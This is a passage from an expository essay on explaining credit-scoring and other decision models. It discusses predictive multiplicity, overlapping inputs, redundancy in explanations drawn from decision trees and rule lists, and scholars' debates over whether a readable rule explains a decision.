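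Advice based on a model also assumes that the decision has no connection with the rest of the applicant's life. She might empty her savings to pay off her cards and then have no deposit for a flat. Another assumption is that moving further in the recommended direction never hurts. This is false for DMG's sample scorecard, which exists only to illustrate the file format. An applicant who followed advice to earn more and raised her income from 1,000 to 1,001 would drop from 41 points to 5 for income. Designers can rule out such drops, but even a short model can have them.

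Barocas and colleagues also object that a lender that discloses only a few inputs gains power over the applicant, because it chooses which inputs she thinks about. A lender that tries to choose in her interest has to guess what she wants or ask about her private life. If it offers her many alternatives, it gradually reveals the model. A published scorecard would let her work out every route to approval and choose for herself, but lenders would still have their reasons for secrecy.

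### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Suppose the bank's analysts built a second scorecard that predicted defaults just as well across past borrowers. It has the same four items, the same maximum points and the same pass mark, and it also gives the applicant 360.

| Item | Maximum | Bank's scorecard | Rival scorecard | Points lost on bank's | Points lost on rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
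| Payment history | 200 | 150 | 120 | 50 | 80 |
| Age of oldest account | 150 | 60 | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 100 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Use of existing credit | 150 | 110 | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| Total | 600 | 360 | 360 | 240 | 240 |

When both scorecards are measured from the maximum, her main reason changes from account age to use of credit. Use of credit ranked last among her reasons on the bank's own scorecard, and account age now ranks third. Her file and the outcome are unchanged. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "decision-basis multiplicity", meaning that models of similar accuracy reach the same decision about a person from different inputs. The paper looks for it by applying post-hoc explanations to pairs of models, and warns that differing explanations do not prove that the models work differently. With two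 scorecards, anyone can read the points and see that they do.

Sudjianto and Burakov wrote the formula that determined who defaulted in their simulation, so they could compare their fitted model with the true one. The two were almost equally good at ranking borrowers by risk, and with the same comparison group they agreed on the leading reason for 93.2% of refused applicants. The remaining 6.8% is far less than the 32% whose leading reason changed with the comparison group, so in this simulation the choice of comparison group mattered more than the choice of model. But their model was fitted to 100,000 records, and the models of two banks with smaller datasets and different inputs might disagree more often.

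Research on the Rashomon set has mostly studied cases where equally good models disagree about the outcome itself. The usual measure, ambiguity, is the share of people for whom at least some of the models give different predictions. It depends on how much extra error an analyst tolerates when deciding which models count as equally accurate. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set as all models whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's, and notes that the right margin depends on the application.

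Simple models have the same problem. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) uses TreeFarms, an algorithm that lists small decision trees of nearly equal accuracy, and works with a set of roughly two million. A bank that picked one of these trees could print it and explain every decision exactly, but would struggle to explain why it had picked that tree. The paper also finds that a fairly small set of models can closely approximate the disagreement among the two million, provided that analysts vary both the data and the model settings. A lender could use such a set to estimate whether other good models would have approved a particular applicant.

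*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports earlier findings that equally accurate models disagree most about people near the cut-off, and that this disagreement disproportionately affects members of minority groups. It argues that an applicant whom one model refuses may have grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved her. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites Meyer and colleagues (2025) as evidence that the people involved regard such arbitrariness as unfair. Choosing a single algorithm doesn't remove this arbitrariness, because *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that one learning procedure can give a person different predictions when it runs on different samples of the same population.

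Models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in how much recourse they offer. Ustun and colleagues fitted nine logistic regressions to the data on credit card customers, varying a penalty that favors models with fewer inputs. The models had almost the same error on new cases. Increasing the penalty produced models that would be easier to read, but it nearly doubled the median difficulty of getting approved, from 20 percentiles to 39. Some people lost their last route to approval because the models had dropped inputs that those people could have changed. Ustun and colleagues caution that on other data the penalty might instead remove inputs that nobody can change. Still, the result shows that a lender can choose a model that offers more recourse with little loss of accuracy.

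### Inputs that overlap

Equally accurate models often differ because their inputs carry overlapping information. People who apply for a lot of credit, for example, may also use a lot of the credit they have. In the extreme case, where two inputs x and z always have the same value, a model that calculates 3x + 3z gives everyone the same score as one that calculates 6x or 9x − 3z. The data provide no basis for preferring any of them, but an applicant would learn from 3x + 3z that both inputs counted against her, from 6x that z was irrelevant, and from 9x − 3z that z helped her.

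Two real inputs rarely match perfectly, but when they are close, a slightly different sample or software setting can shift weight from one to the other. This can change the reasons completely while hardly changing the total score.

Lipton's early KDnuggets essay *The Myth of Model Interpretability* describes a linear model that predicts diabetes. A doctor might expect sugar intake to have a positive weight and exercise a negative one. But if the model also includes blood glucose, which predicts diabetes much better, most of the weight will go to blood glucose. The sign of a weight can even reverse, as with vaccination in Lipton's flu model. A patient who read such a model could conclude that sugar was harmless, when the weight only means that sugar intake adds little to the prediction once blood glucose is known.

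An odd result in Ustun and colleagues' experiment on age may have a similar cause. They list the changes that would get a 28-year-old approved by the model fitted to all ages, and one is an increase from zero to one in the number of times the person has been 60 to 89 days late with a payment. This describes the model correctly, but no bank could send it to a customer. The model counts payments that are 30 to 59 days late separately, and people who are late once are often late again, so overlap between these counts is a likely cause of the coefficient's strange sign.

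Traditional scorecards are particularly prone to double counting. Analysts first give each range of an item a value that reflects how common it is among defaulters compared with other borrowers, and a regression then weights the items. By this measure, in a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, using less than 20% of available credit cut the odds of default by about 80% when considered on its own. Once the rest of the file was known, it cut them by only about 40% for people with long credit histories, because missed payments and enquiries already conveyed much of the same information. For people with short histories, the reduction was about 10%. The regression can shrink the points for low use, but it applies the same weight to everyone, so the points cannot match what the item adds to each person's file.

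Additive models have this problem with curves instead of weights. If the applicant's age and the age of their oldest account rise together, the fitting algorithm can put a bump in one curve and a matching dip in the other while barely changing anyone's total. Someone who looks at only one curve might then see a higher risk around age 40 that the other curve cancels.

Such a curve also covers combinations of inputs that rarely occur. Carrillo and colleagues describe this problem in partial-dependence plots, which show the average prediction if everyone had the same value of one input. When inputs are correlated, the average includes unlikely cases, such as a 22-year-old with a 15-year-old bank account, so the plot can misestimate the input's effect. In a purely additive model, the plot has the same shape as the model's own curve for that input.

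Analysts can reduce overlap by combining related inputs or dropping some of them. Sudjianto and Burakov treat credit limit, balance and the share of the limit in use as one group, since any two of them determine the third. Grouping makes the reasons more stable but vaguer. An applicant who hears that "revolving credit" was her main problem doesn't know whether her balance was too high or her limit too low. If analysts drop an input instead, the remaining one reflects the effect of both, and the applicant may wrongly conclude that the dropped one has no connection with her score.

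### Whether a stated baseline solves the problem

A lender could reply that none of this makes its reasons arbitrary, because it used one scorecard to make the decision and a rival scorecard is as irrelevant as another bank's lending policy. If the lender also states its baseline, anyone with the same file and scorecard will calculate the same reasons in the same order. DMG's procedure also settles ties, by listing first whichever item appears first in the file. The CFPB's interpretation supports part of this reply, because it calls for the factors "actually scored", which are the factors in the lender's own model.

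The reply is convincing about auditing. With a fixed scorecard, an inspector can repeat the calculation and catch a lender that changes its baseline from one applicant to the next to avoid an embarrassing reason. A simple model makes this easier because the inspector needs only a list of points and some subtraction. To check one of Sudjianto and Burakov's explanations, the inspector would need the whole set of trees, the 50 comparison records and the rule for choosing them.

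But a reproducible reason can still come from an unsuitable baseline. Sudjianto and Burakov say that their own method's contributions add up exactly to the difference between the applicant and the comparison group, but that this doesn't show it was the right group. The applicant also has to know what the baseline is, and the American rules don't require the notice to include it. A creditor need not describe how or why a factor hurt her, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or whose residence hers was compared with.

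The model may also change before the advice can help her. Barocas and colleagues point out that any advice about what to change assumes the model is stable over time, and lenders do refit their models. Suppose the applicant stops applying for credit until she has full points for enquiries, and nothing else in her file changes. On the bank's current scorecard, her total would rise from 360 to 420 and she would get the loan. If the bank had switched to the rival scorecard by then, her total would be 380 and the bank would refuse her again.

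## Mathematical results on explanations read from trees and rules

A decision tree sends each person down one path, and a rule list applies one rule to each person. Since 2020, computer scientists who work on logic have checked whether that path or rule explains the output. They found that paths often include conditions that made no difference to the output, and that meeting the conditions of the rule that applied does not always guarantee the output. Trees and rule lists therefore have their own problems as explanations, even though they seem to avoid the problem with scorecards, which is that a lender has to choose a baseline before it can name a main reason.

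### Sufficient reasons, contrastive explanations and redundancy

Let κ be a model, v one person's inputs and c the output, so that κ(v) = c. A set S of inputs is a sufficient reason for c if it passes two tests:

- Every possible combination of inputs x that matches v on S has κ(x) = c.
- No smaller set inside S passes the first test.

S passes the first test if the person's values on S fix the output whatever the other inputs are. It passes the second if removing any input from S would break that guarantee. S need not be the shortest sufficient reason, since one person can have a sufficient reason with three inputs and another with four.

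A contrastive explanation explains why the output was not a different one. It is a minimal set of inputs that could be changed to alter the output while all other inputs stayed the same. Formally, some x with κ(x) ≠ c matches v on every input outside the set, and no proper subset has this property.

Every sufficient reason shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation. If they shared none, changing the inputs in the contrastive explanation could alter the output while leaving the sufficient reason intact, which is impossible because the sufficient reason guarantees the original output.

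Redundancy is the share of conditions in a stated explanation that could be dropped without making it false. If an explanation has five conditions and two are enough, its redundancy is 60%.

### A path with three unnecessary conditions

*No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) applies these definitions to a small tree about tic-tac-toe. The tree came from an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, which searches for accurate trees with few branches. It checks up to five squares of a finished game for an X and predicts whether the player using X won. These are its eight paths, with a dash where the path skips a square:

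| Middle | Top left | Bottom right | Bottom left | Top right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | – | – | – | 1 (won) |
| no X | X | – | X | – | 1 |
| no X | X | – | no X | X | 1 |
| no X | X | – | no X | no X | 0 (did not win) |
| no X | no X | no X | – | – | 0 |
| no X | no X | X | X | – | 1 |
| no X | no X | X | no X | X | 1 |
| no X | no X | X | no X | no X | 0 |

Suppose a board has an X in the bottom right and top right squares but not in the other three. Its inputs, in column order, are (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). The board follows the seventh path, which tests all five squares, and the output is 1. Someone reading the path would give five conditions as the explanation.

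Two of the five conditions, an X in the top right and an X in the bottom right, are enough. Only three paths lead to 0. One requires the bottom right to have no X, and the other two require the top right to have no X, so an X in both squares rules out all three, whatever the other squares contain. The remaining three conditions, or 60%, are redundant. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think most people would not find the two-square answer by looking at the tree. That seems plausible, but they did not test it.

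The path also misleadingly includes "no X in the middle" among the conditions for predicting a win, even though an X there would have led to the same prediction.

Redundant conditions in a path matter more when the prediction is about a person. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) analyse a published tree for predicting reoffending. It predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend. The path tests all three facts, but age and prior offences are enough to produce that result. An official who read out the whole path would tell this person that having no juvenile crimes was one of the reasons for the prediction.

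### A rule that does not guarantee its output

Rule lists can have a worse problem. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give this list, in which each of the inputs x1 to x6 is either 0 or 1:

1. If x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, the output is 1.
2. Otherwise, if x2 = 1, x4 = 1 and x6 = 1, the output is 0.
3. Otherwise, if x1 = 0 and x3 = 1, the output is 1.
4. Otherwise, if x4 = 1 and x6 = 1, the output is 0.
5. Otherwise, if x1 = 0 and x3 = 0, the output is 1.
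6. Otherwise, if x6 = 1, the output is 0.
7. Otherwise, the output is 1.

Suppose that an output of 1 means a loan and 0 a refusal, and that an applicant's inputs are (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1). Rule 2 is the first that fits, so the bank refuses her. It would be false for the bank to explain that it refuses everyone for whom x2, x4 and x6 are all 1, because rule 1 comes first and approves such people if x1 and x3 are also 1.

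A correct explanation has to include the reason rule 1 did not apply. The applicant fails both of its conditions, and the bank can mention either. Adding x1 = 0 to the three conditions of rule 2 gives a sufficient reason with four inputs, none of which can be dropped. Adding x3 = 0 instead makes x2 unnecessary, because the bank would refuse her under rule 4 anyway, and leaves the shorter reason x3 = 0, x4 = 1 and x6 = 1.

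She cannot tell directly from either reason what to change. If she changed only x3, rule 2 would still lead to a refusal, even though x3 is part of the shorter reason. Her contrastive explanations are x4 alone, x6 alone, x1 and x3 together, and x2 and x3 together.

Another of their lists has a rule with five conditions, but the first two are enough to guarantee its output. If any of the other three failed, the rule before this one or one of the two rules after it would give the same output. A reader can see this only by checking rules that never applied to the person.

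The false explanation arises when a list mixes rules with different outputs. It does not arise in simpler lists such as Rudin's Florida list, where all three rules predict arrest, so meeting any one of them guarantees that prediction, whatever their order.

### What the theorems establish

Izza and colleagues prove that some redundancy in decision trees is unavoidable. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of ten faults on file. Any tree that applies this policy correctly must check the faults one after another, because ruling out one fault still leaves the others to check. An applicant whose only fault is the last one checked therefore follows a path with ten conditions. Nine of them require the other faults to be absent, and these are redundant because the last fault alone is enough for a refusal.

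The same argument works for any number of faults, and even for the smallest possible tree, so a path can list every input when one would be enough. In this example, though, anyone who reads nine clean entries and one bankruptcy will use common sense to pick out the bankruptcy. The tic-tac-toe tree is harder to read because whether an X in one square matters depends on the other squares.

The researchers also prove that a tree has no redundancy only if the conditions on each path already form a sufficient reason. They argue that few trees learned from data will meet this requirement.

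A computer can quickly remove redundant conditions from a tree's path. For each input on the path, it removes the conditions on that input and checks whether the tree could now give a different output. If it could, the computer puts the conditions back. Otherwise it leaves them out. The time this takes grows roughly with the size of the tree multiplied by the number of inputs. Contrastive explanations for trees are also quick to compute, because each corresponds to a path to a different output. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is much harder, even for a tree.

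For rule lists, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change of inputs would alter the output. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. The proof converts a standard NP-complete problem into a rule list. The problem is to decide whether some combination of true and false values satisfies every requirement in a set, where a requirement might be "A or B or not C". In the rule list, each requirement becomes a rule that gives 0 if the values break it, and a later rule gives 1. Changing the output from 0 to 1 therefore requires finding values that satisfy every requirement.

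The theorem describes how the difficulty grows, so it has little bearing on a list of three rules, which anyone can check quickly. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) similarly finds that, across a wider range of models, most such problems are hard in general, but some become manageable when the model or the explanation is small.

Someone working by hand has to search the whole model to find out which conditions matter. For a tree, they must compare the path with every path that leads to a different output. For a rule list, they must check the earlier rules to make the explanation correct and the later rules to make it short. An applicant who receives only her own path or rule cannot do this.

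### Redundancy in trees and lists learned from data

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured how much redundancy appears in practice. They trained models on public datasets using Interpretable AI's commercial tree-learning software, an older tree-learning program called ITI, and CN2, a well-known algorithm for rule lists. They limited Interpretable AI's trees to a depth of six questions in one set of runs and eight in another.

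For each case in a dataset, the researchers wrote down the explanation a reader would get by following a simple procedure. For a tree, this was the path. For a rule list, it was the rule that applied plus the first unmet condition of each earlier rule. A program then removed conditions until every remaining one was necessary. The researchers recorded the lowest, average and highest redundancy for each dataset.

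On each method's worst dataset, the program could drop on average about 60% of the conditions for Interpretable AI's trees, about 50% for CN2's lists, and an even larger share for ITI's trees. These worst-case averages do not describe a typical explanation. On many datasets, at least some explanations had no redundant conditions. Other explanations were 80% to 100% redundant. An explanation can be 100% redundant only if the model gives the same output for every input.

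Izza and colleagues found at least one unnecessary condition in 55% to 75% of the paths in several trees that earlier papers had presented as optimal and sparse. They also found redundancy in many textbook examples. One textbook tree predicts that a user will read a short follow-up post by a known author, but it would make the same prediction whether or not the post was a follow-up. On some more complex datasets, a path could contain more than seven unnecessary inputs for each necessary one.

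Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, in which the longest paths have 19 conditions. On one of these paths, which ends in a diagnosis of the disease, at least 10 of the conditions were unnecessary. They counted these by hand because they could not obtain the tree in a form that software could analyse. The result covers only this path, and shorter paths may have fewer unnecessary conditions.

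### How much redundancy matters

A path with redundant conditions is still true of the model, since everyone who meets all its conditions gets the same output. But it can mislead people who use explanations to decide what to do next. An applicant who reads six conditions may spend months changing a redundant one. Izza and colleagues similarly worry that doctors might be distracted from the symptoms that decided a diagnosis.

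Removing the redundancy also helps someone who suspects an error in their file. If the entries in a sufficient reason are correct, a mistake anywhere else cannot have changed the output. A patient whose path has 19 questions might therefore need to check nine entries or fewer.

Another reply is that software can shorten the explanations. In the experiment, the checks took a small fraction of a second per case, even for rule lists, where the general problem is hard. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves consider this speed a good reason to use trees and lists. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations also doesn't apply to the shortened explanation, since it comes from the model itself. However, the need for software weakens the claim that an interpretable model needs no separate explanation. Somebody has to run the program on the whole model, and an applicant must rely on the lender to do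 it.

The strongest objection to measuring redundancy is that a shorter reason may not be more useful. A sufficient reason might consist of a person's age and a past bankruptcy, neither of which they can change. A sufficient reason also has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including impossible ones, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history. It can therefore include conditions that no real applicant would need. Izza and colleagues describe a version of their method that lets analysts exclude impossible combinations.

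They also point out that a range can be more informative than a value. An applicant who owes 42% of her income learns more from "debt above 35% of income" than from "debt of 42%". The tree's path already contains these ranges, so in this respect it is better than a list of her values. The best explanation may be the path's conditions with the unnecessary ones removed.

### Scorecards and additive models

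The same definitions apply to a scorecard, although it has no path. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show in *Additive Models Explained* that the shortest sufficient reason is quick to find when each input has only a few possible values. For a refusal, the method calculates how many points each input could gain if its value changed. It then lets the inputs vary, starting with those that could gain least, and stops before their combined gain could reverse the decision. The inputs that remain fixed are the shortest sufficient reason.

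The invented applicant from the four-item scorecard was 40 points short of the pass mark and could make up the gap on any one item, so her only sufficient reason contains all four. If the pass mark were 520, she would be 160 points short. Use of credit, payment history and enquiries could add only 150 points in total, so the age of her oldest account would be a sufficient reason by itself.

The applicant who nearly passed thus gets the longest explanation, and the one who cannot pass today gets the shortest. A contrastive explanation is far more useful to the applicant who nearly passed, because changing any single item could be enough to pass.

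Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz prove that the problem becomes hard for EBMs when inputs can take any value on a continuous scale or in a very large range. Each curve is then a sum of many trees, and finding its highest or lowest point can take too long. Analysts usually group inputs into bins before fitting an EBM, which makes the calculation quick again. Even with bins, it remains hard to determine whether a given input could ever change anyone's outcome. Explaining to an applicant why the bank's model refused her may therefore be easier than telling her whether it ever uses age to refuse people.

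Reading the curves by eye can also mislead. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies additive models whose curves are small neural networks. In an example from FICO's home-equity loan data, a user might conclude that one input alone guarantees a positive output, although small changes to either of two other inputs can reverse it. The paper's algorithm finds the shortest sufficient reason efficiently, but its guarantee can be narrower than the one for trees, covering only modest changes to the other inputs rather than every value they could take.

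These results assume that each curve depends on one input. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow terms that combine several inputs. They prove that for some fixed number of inputs per term, finding the shortest sufficient reason is as hard as it is for an unrestricted neural network. The proof does not settle whether this is true of pairs, the only combinations that EBMs normally use. The problem becomes manageable again if the inputs that interact form small, separate groups.

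They tested their method on models with pairs that met this condition. On the FICO data, the shortest reasons contained 21% of the inputs on average, while two standard methods that drop one input at a time gave reasons with 55% and 62%. On the German credit data, the new method's reasons contained 31% of the inputs, and the other two methods' reasons contained 66% and 55%. Dropping inputs one by one can therefore produce an explanation much longer than the shortest one. However, the shortest reasons were slow to compute, taking about 12 minutes each on the FICO data.

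### Shortening the model instead of the explanation

A lender could instead simplify the model itself and use the shorter version to make decisions. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) starts from an equation for predicting loan default that multiplies 42 inputs, each raised to some power. The whole equation is visible, but it is too long to be much use as an explanation. The researchers shortened it in several ways and tested each version as a model in its own right.

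The table shows the results for about 395,000 loans. On the accuracy measure, 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.10. The last column shows how closely each version's ranking of the loans matches the full equation's, with 1 for an identical order.

| Version | Accuracy | Agreement with full equation |
|---|---|---|
| Full equation, 42 inputs | 0.886 | 1 |
| Equation cut to about seven inputs | 0.885 | 0.846 |
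| Rule that keeps only the direction of each effect | 0.642 | 0.568 |
| Scorecard with yes-or-no conditions | 0.329 | 0.206 |
| Count of conditions met | 0.300 | 0.196 |

Removing most of the inputs barely reduced accuracy, but it changed the order of some loans. A lender could therefore make decisions with the seven-input equation, and the equation would explain them faithfully. If the lender made decisions with the full equation and used the short one only to explain them, some of the explanations would be wrong. The gap between accuracy and agreement was clearer on a dataset of 30,000 credit customers, where the rule that kept only directions was as accurate as the full equation (0.381 against 0.380), but its agreement with the full equation was only 0.744.

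The poor result for scorecards doesn't show that they are bad models, because Lumadjeng and colleagues split each input at its median instead of looking for better cut-offs. They did this to isolate the loss in performance from turning numbers into yes-or-no conditions. Their loan model also uses inputs such as the date and size of the last payment, which exist only after the lender has paid out the money, so the model could help a lender monitor its loans but could not explain why the lender refused one.

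In a survey, the researchers showed the four shortened versions to 36 people, nearly all finance professionals or AI researchers. On average, respondents found the rule, the scorecard and the count easier to understand than the shortened equation. The finance professionals most often preferred the rule, and the AI researchers preferred the scorecard or the count. The survey did not cover borrowers as a group.

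Even the scorecard allows more than one explanation of the same decision. It has seven conditions, worth 5, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points, and flags a loan that reaches 11 points. If a loan meets all seven, the two 5-point conditions and any 1-point condition form a sufficient reason. Another sufficient reason consists of one 5-point condition, both 2-point conditions and two 1-point conditions. The first has three conditions and the second has five, and removing any condition from either would leave fewer than 11 points.

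## Arguments over whether showing the rule explains the decision

In the mathematical results, an explanation is a true statement about how a model's inputs determine its output. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a statement explains a decision to the person affected, even when the statement is exact and has no unnecessary conditions.

### The rule as the actual reason

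The argument for showing the rule has two premises. The first is that explaining a decision means giving the reasons that actually produced it. The second is that when a bank decides with a readable model, those reasons are the rule and the applicant's file. Rudin's claim that a readable model's explanations are faithful to its calculation supports the second premise. The first needs its own defence, because a bank might think any respectable reason is enough, even one that did not produce the decision.

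Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, offer that defence. They imagine a law school that admits students on their college grades and their score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The school divides the test score by 100, divides the grade average by 2, and admits anyone whose total exceeds 3.5. A student with a perfect grade average of 4.0 needs more than 150 on the test. A rejected student can then work out whether to spend the next year on grades or on the test.

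Suppose the school uses a neural network and explains its decisions with LIME, a popular post-hoc method that fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one applicant. A formula fitted to average applicants can be badly wrong for others. In the example, a student who scored 175 on the test would conclude from the formula that a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires about 3.4. The school could fit a new formula for each applicant, but two students who compared their letters might then find that neither formula reproduces the network's decisions about both of them.

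Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design". They give the analogy of a prisoner who asks a court clerk why the judge refused parole. The clerk notices that everyone released that morning had earned a high school equivalency diploma, which the prisoner lacks, and offers this as the reason. That reason fits the morning's cases, but the judge may never have considered diplomas, and the prisoner could spend a year earning one that makes no difference.

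The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that an explanation need not give the actual reasons for a decision. As Babic and Cohen describe her view, people need a decision to be justifiable by the rules of their community. A bank could therefore cite any legitimate reason that fits the applicant's file, such as a low income, even if it didn't produce the refusal. In philosophers' terms, Hadfield accepts normative reasons, which would justify the decision, even when they differ from the motivating reasons that moved the decision-maker.

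Babic and Cohen reply that people can't plan around a reason that played no part in the decision. A legitimate reason can also be a pretext. A judge might cite a lack of remorse to justify harsh sentences, but only when the defendant is black. The sentencing would be discriminatory even if the stated reason were acceptable in each case. Courts tolerate some of this from human judges, who may not know their own motives, but Babic and Cohen see no excuse for it when an interpretable model can supply the actual reasons.

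This answers Hadfield well, but it doesn't show that a readable rule is necessary. A bank can also rerun a black box on an altered file, and Babic and Cohen accept that doing so has "limited benefits".

A readable rule can mislead people too. Babic and Cohen refine their admissions rule by adding a minimum grade average of 3.7 and a minimum test score of 164. An applicant who exactly meets both minimums has a total of 3.49, so nearly everyone who meets them also has a high enough total. The requirement on the total now affects hardly anyone, although it looks like the main part of the rule.

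Babic and Cohen propose a presumption in favour of interpretable models, but not a law requiring them everywhere. They would sometimes accept a less accurate model to make the reasons for a decision visible, for example in organ allocation or criminal justice. They concede that a rule with 10,000 inputs would no longer help anyone plan.

### Calculation and causes

Babic and Cohen describe the law school's threshold as a causal explanation "within the model", since raising a student's grades or test score far enough would change the output. A different objection is that the model doesn't explain causes outside it. A bank refuses people loans because it expects them not to repay. Explaining that expectation requires saying why a missed payment or a new job is a sign that someone may not repay, but a model fitted to past records contains only correlations.

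Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, argues that a linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but "decidedly not" in the sense of explaining which workings of the world it depends on. Lipton thinks nearly the opposite is true of human decision-makers. A loan officer may be unable to state how much weight they give to a job loss, but can describe how it affects a household's finances. Lipton adds that critics often blame neural networks for failings that linear models share, such as not distinguishing essential correlations from spurious ones.

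A readable model can still misrepresent causes. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, simulated 8,000 production batches in a factory. Batch size affected both the number of workers and the energy used, but the number of workers had no effect on energy. Models that predicted energy from all the inputs still gave substantial weight to the number of workers. These included an additive model and a short equation, both of which anyone could inspect.

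Both models predicted new batches well, with errors of about 0.2% for the additive model and 0.7% for the equation. When Zapata Gonzalez used them to predict what would happen if every batch had 300 units, the errors rose to about 10% and 42%, respectively. A manager who saw the number of workers in the equation could cut staff without saving any energy.

When the same kinds of model followed the true causal structure, their errors on the 300-unit question stayed below half a percent. However, the study gave them that structure, which a lender would have to guess or infer. It also did not test whether people understood the models. Causal versions also did better on what-if questions in four benchmark datasets, but every model's median error on those datasets exceeded 100%.

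Defenders of showing the rule can reply that the applicant asked why the bank refused her, not why people default. The bank's rule does cause the refusal, whatever causes default, and she can work out from the scorecard alone how to gain the points she lacks. The objection matters more when the scorecard is used as advice, because she might gain the points without becoming any more likely to repay, and end up with a loan she can't afford.

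Knowing the causes might not satisfy her either. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that human behaviour has many causes, including mood, sleep and food, so a true causal account can be as strange as any correlation. They think the only advantage of a causal account would be more reliable predictions. The factory simulation suggests another advantage, since the causal models were not consistently better at ordinary prediction but did far better on the what-if question.

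### Describing a rule and justifying it

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two complaints about models. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't make sense of the pattern behind them. They quote the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers using the fruit people eat for breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to them. If a scorecard had a line for breakfast fruit, an applicant would know exactly how many points she lost for eating bananas, but she might still not understand why bananas mattered.

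A short model can still use such inputs. Selbst and Barocas note that Rudin and two colleagues, in building simple models to predict reoffending, used only inputs with an intuitive connection to the outcome. The models therefore made sense partly because the researchers had chosen intuitive inputs.

The argument is that describing a rule only establishes what the rule is. Whether a lender should use it depends on whether the pattern is real and whether it is fair to judge people by it, and the description establishes neither. So even a perfectly clear description doesn't justify a decision. Selbst and Barocas think people overlook this because their intuition supplies the missing justification. Someone who reads "missed payments" on a scorecard assumes, without noticing, that people who miss payments are unreliable borrowers. Intuition works well enough for rules that are obviously sensible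 or outrageous, but fails for real patterns that seem strange, which are the ones machine learning is most valuable for finding.

Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they faced. This record could show that the developers took care, even when nobody can explain a pattern. But the developers would write it themselves, and they could still produce an unfair rule despite taking care.

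One argument for showing the rule is that people can hardly object to a rule they can't see. Selbst and Barocas agree that a model has to be understandable before anyone can evaluate it. Babic and Cohen give the example of a patient who is denied a transplant and wants to know whether age, income or religion counted. With a readable model, the patient could find out immediately and, if religion did count, would need no documentation to object. Burgess's parole scorecard is a real example of a rule that many readers would reject on sight.

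Scholars also disagree about what explanations are for. Babic and Cohen value them largely because they help people plan. Selbst and Barocas had already criticised this aim as too limited, because it takes the rule for granted and teaches people to "play it better". They also argue that it shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected. This criticism seems too harsh on explanations that help someone get a loan, but an applicant who learns to make fewer credit enquiries still hasn't learned whether the bank should penalise enquiries.

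### Simplicity and trust in medicine

People might also trust a short rule more than they should. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, observes that philosophers and scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories, other things being equal, because they consider it more elegant or closer to the truth. If doctors and patients think about models the same way, they may take a model's simplicity as a sign that it is right. This is a conjecture, not an experimental finding.

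Grote conditionally defends interpretable models in medicine, but says their benefits need proper justification beyond toy examples. One hoped-for benefit is that a model will work in hospitals other than those that supplied its data, though Grote argues that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Inspection can still reveal some problems. Researchers found that many deep learning models for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on text markers, image edges or the position of patients' shoulders. Anyone who knew this would have had good reason not to trust the models elsewhere.

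Some philosophers reply that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, so on this view they could also rely on an opaque model that has proved accurate. Grote objects that a model's test results don't carry over to new settings the way the results of randomised drug trials do.

Grote doubts that very simple models are feasible for clinical use and prefers neural networks with some interpretable components. One such network examines mammograms by comparing them with earlier cases, as radiologists do. Grote also opposes giving patients personalized explanations of a model's output, because interpreting charts and statistical summaries burdens them too much. Grote would instead have a clinician or a consent form describe how the model works in general. This seems reasonable when patients have a doctor to help them, but someone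 refused a loan usually has only the lender's staff to ask.

### Adding explanations to a readable model

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that readable models and added explanations aren't alternatives, because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. A formula alone doesn't show which past cases influenced it most, or how well it fits the data. Leblanc uses an example from the statistician Francis Anscombe, who constructed four datasets that look very different on a graph but produce almost the same regression line. Someone who sees only the line can't tell which dataset it came from.

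A readable formula also does not show whether a model is fair, so Leblanc says that interpretability provides "clarity, not a guarantee". Even if a lender leaves sex out of a scorecard, other inputs can still carry information about it, so an inspector has to compare outcomes for men and women.

However, a readable model lets people check the explanations they receive. If a bank says account age lowered an applicant's score by 90 points, anyone with the scorecard can verify it. This matters because the bank and the applicant often have opposing interests.

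Leblanc goes too far in saying that explanations are always wrong, though less wrong for simple models. An added explanation can be incomplete without being false, as when it gives a decision tree's path without the unnecessary conditions.

### Explainable models and explained models

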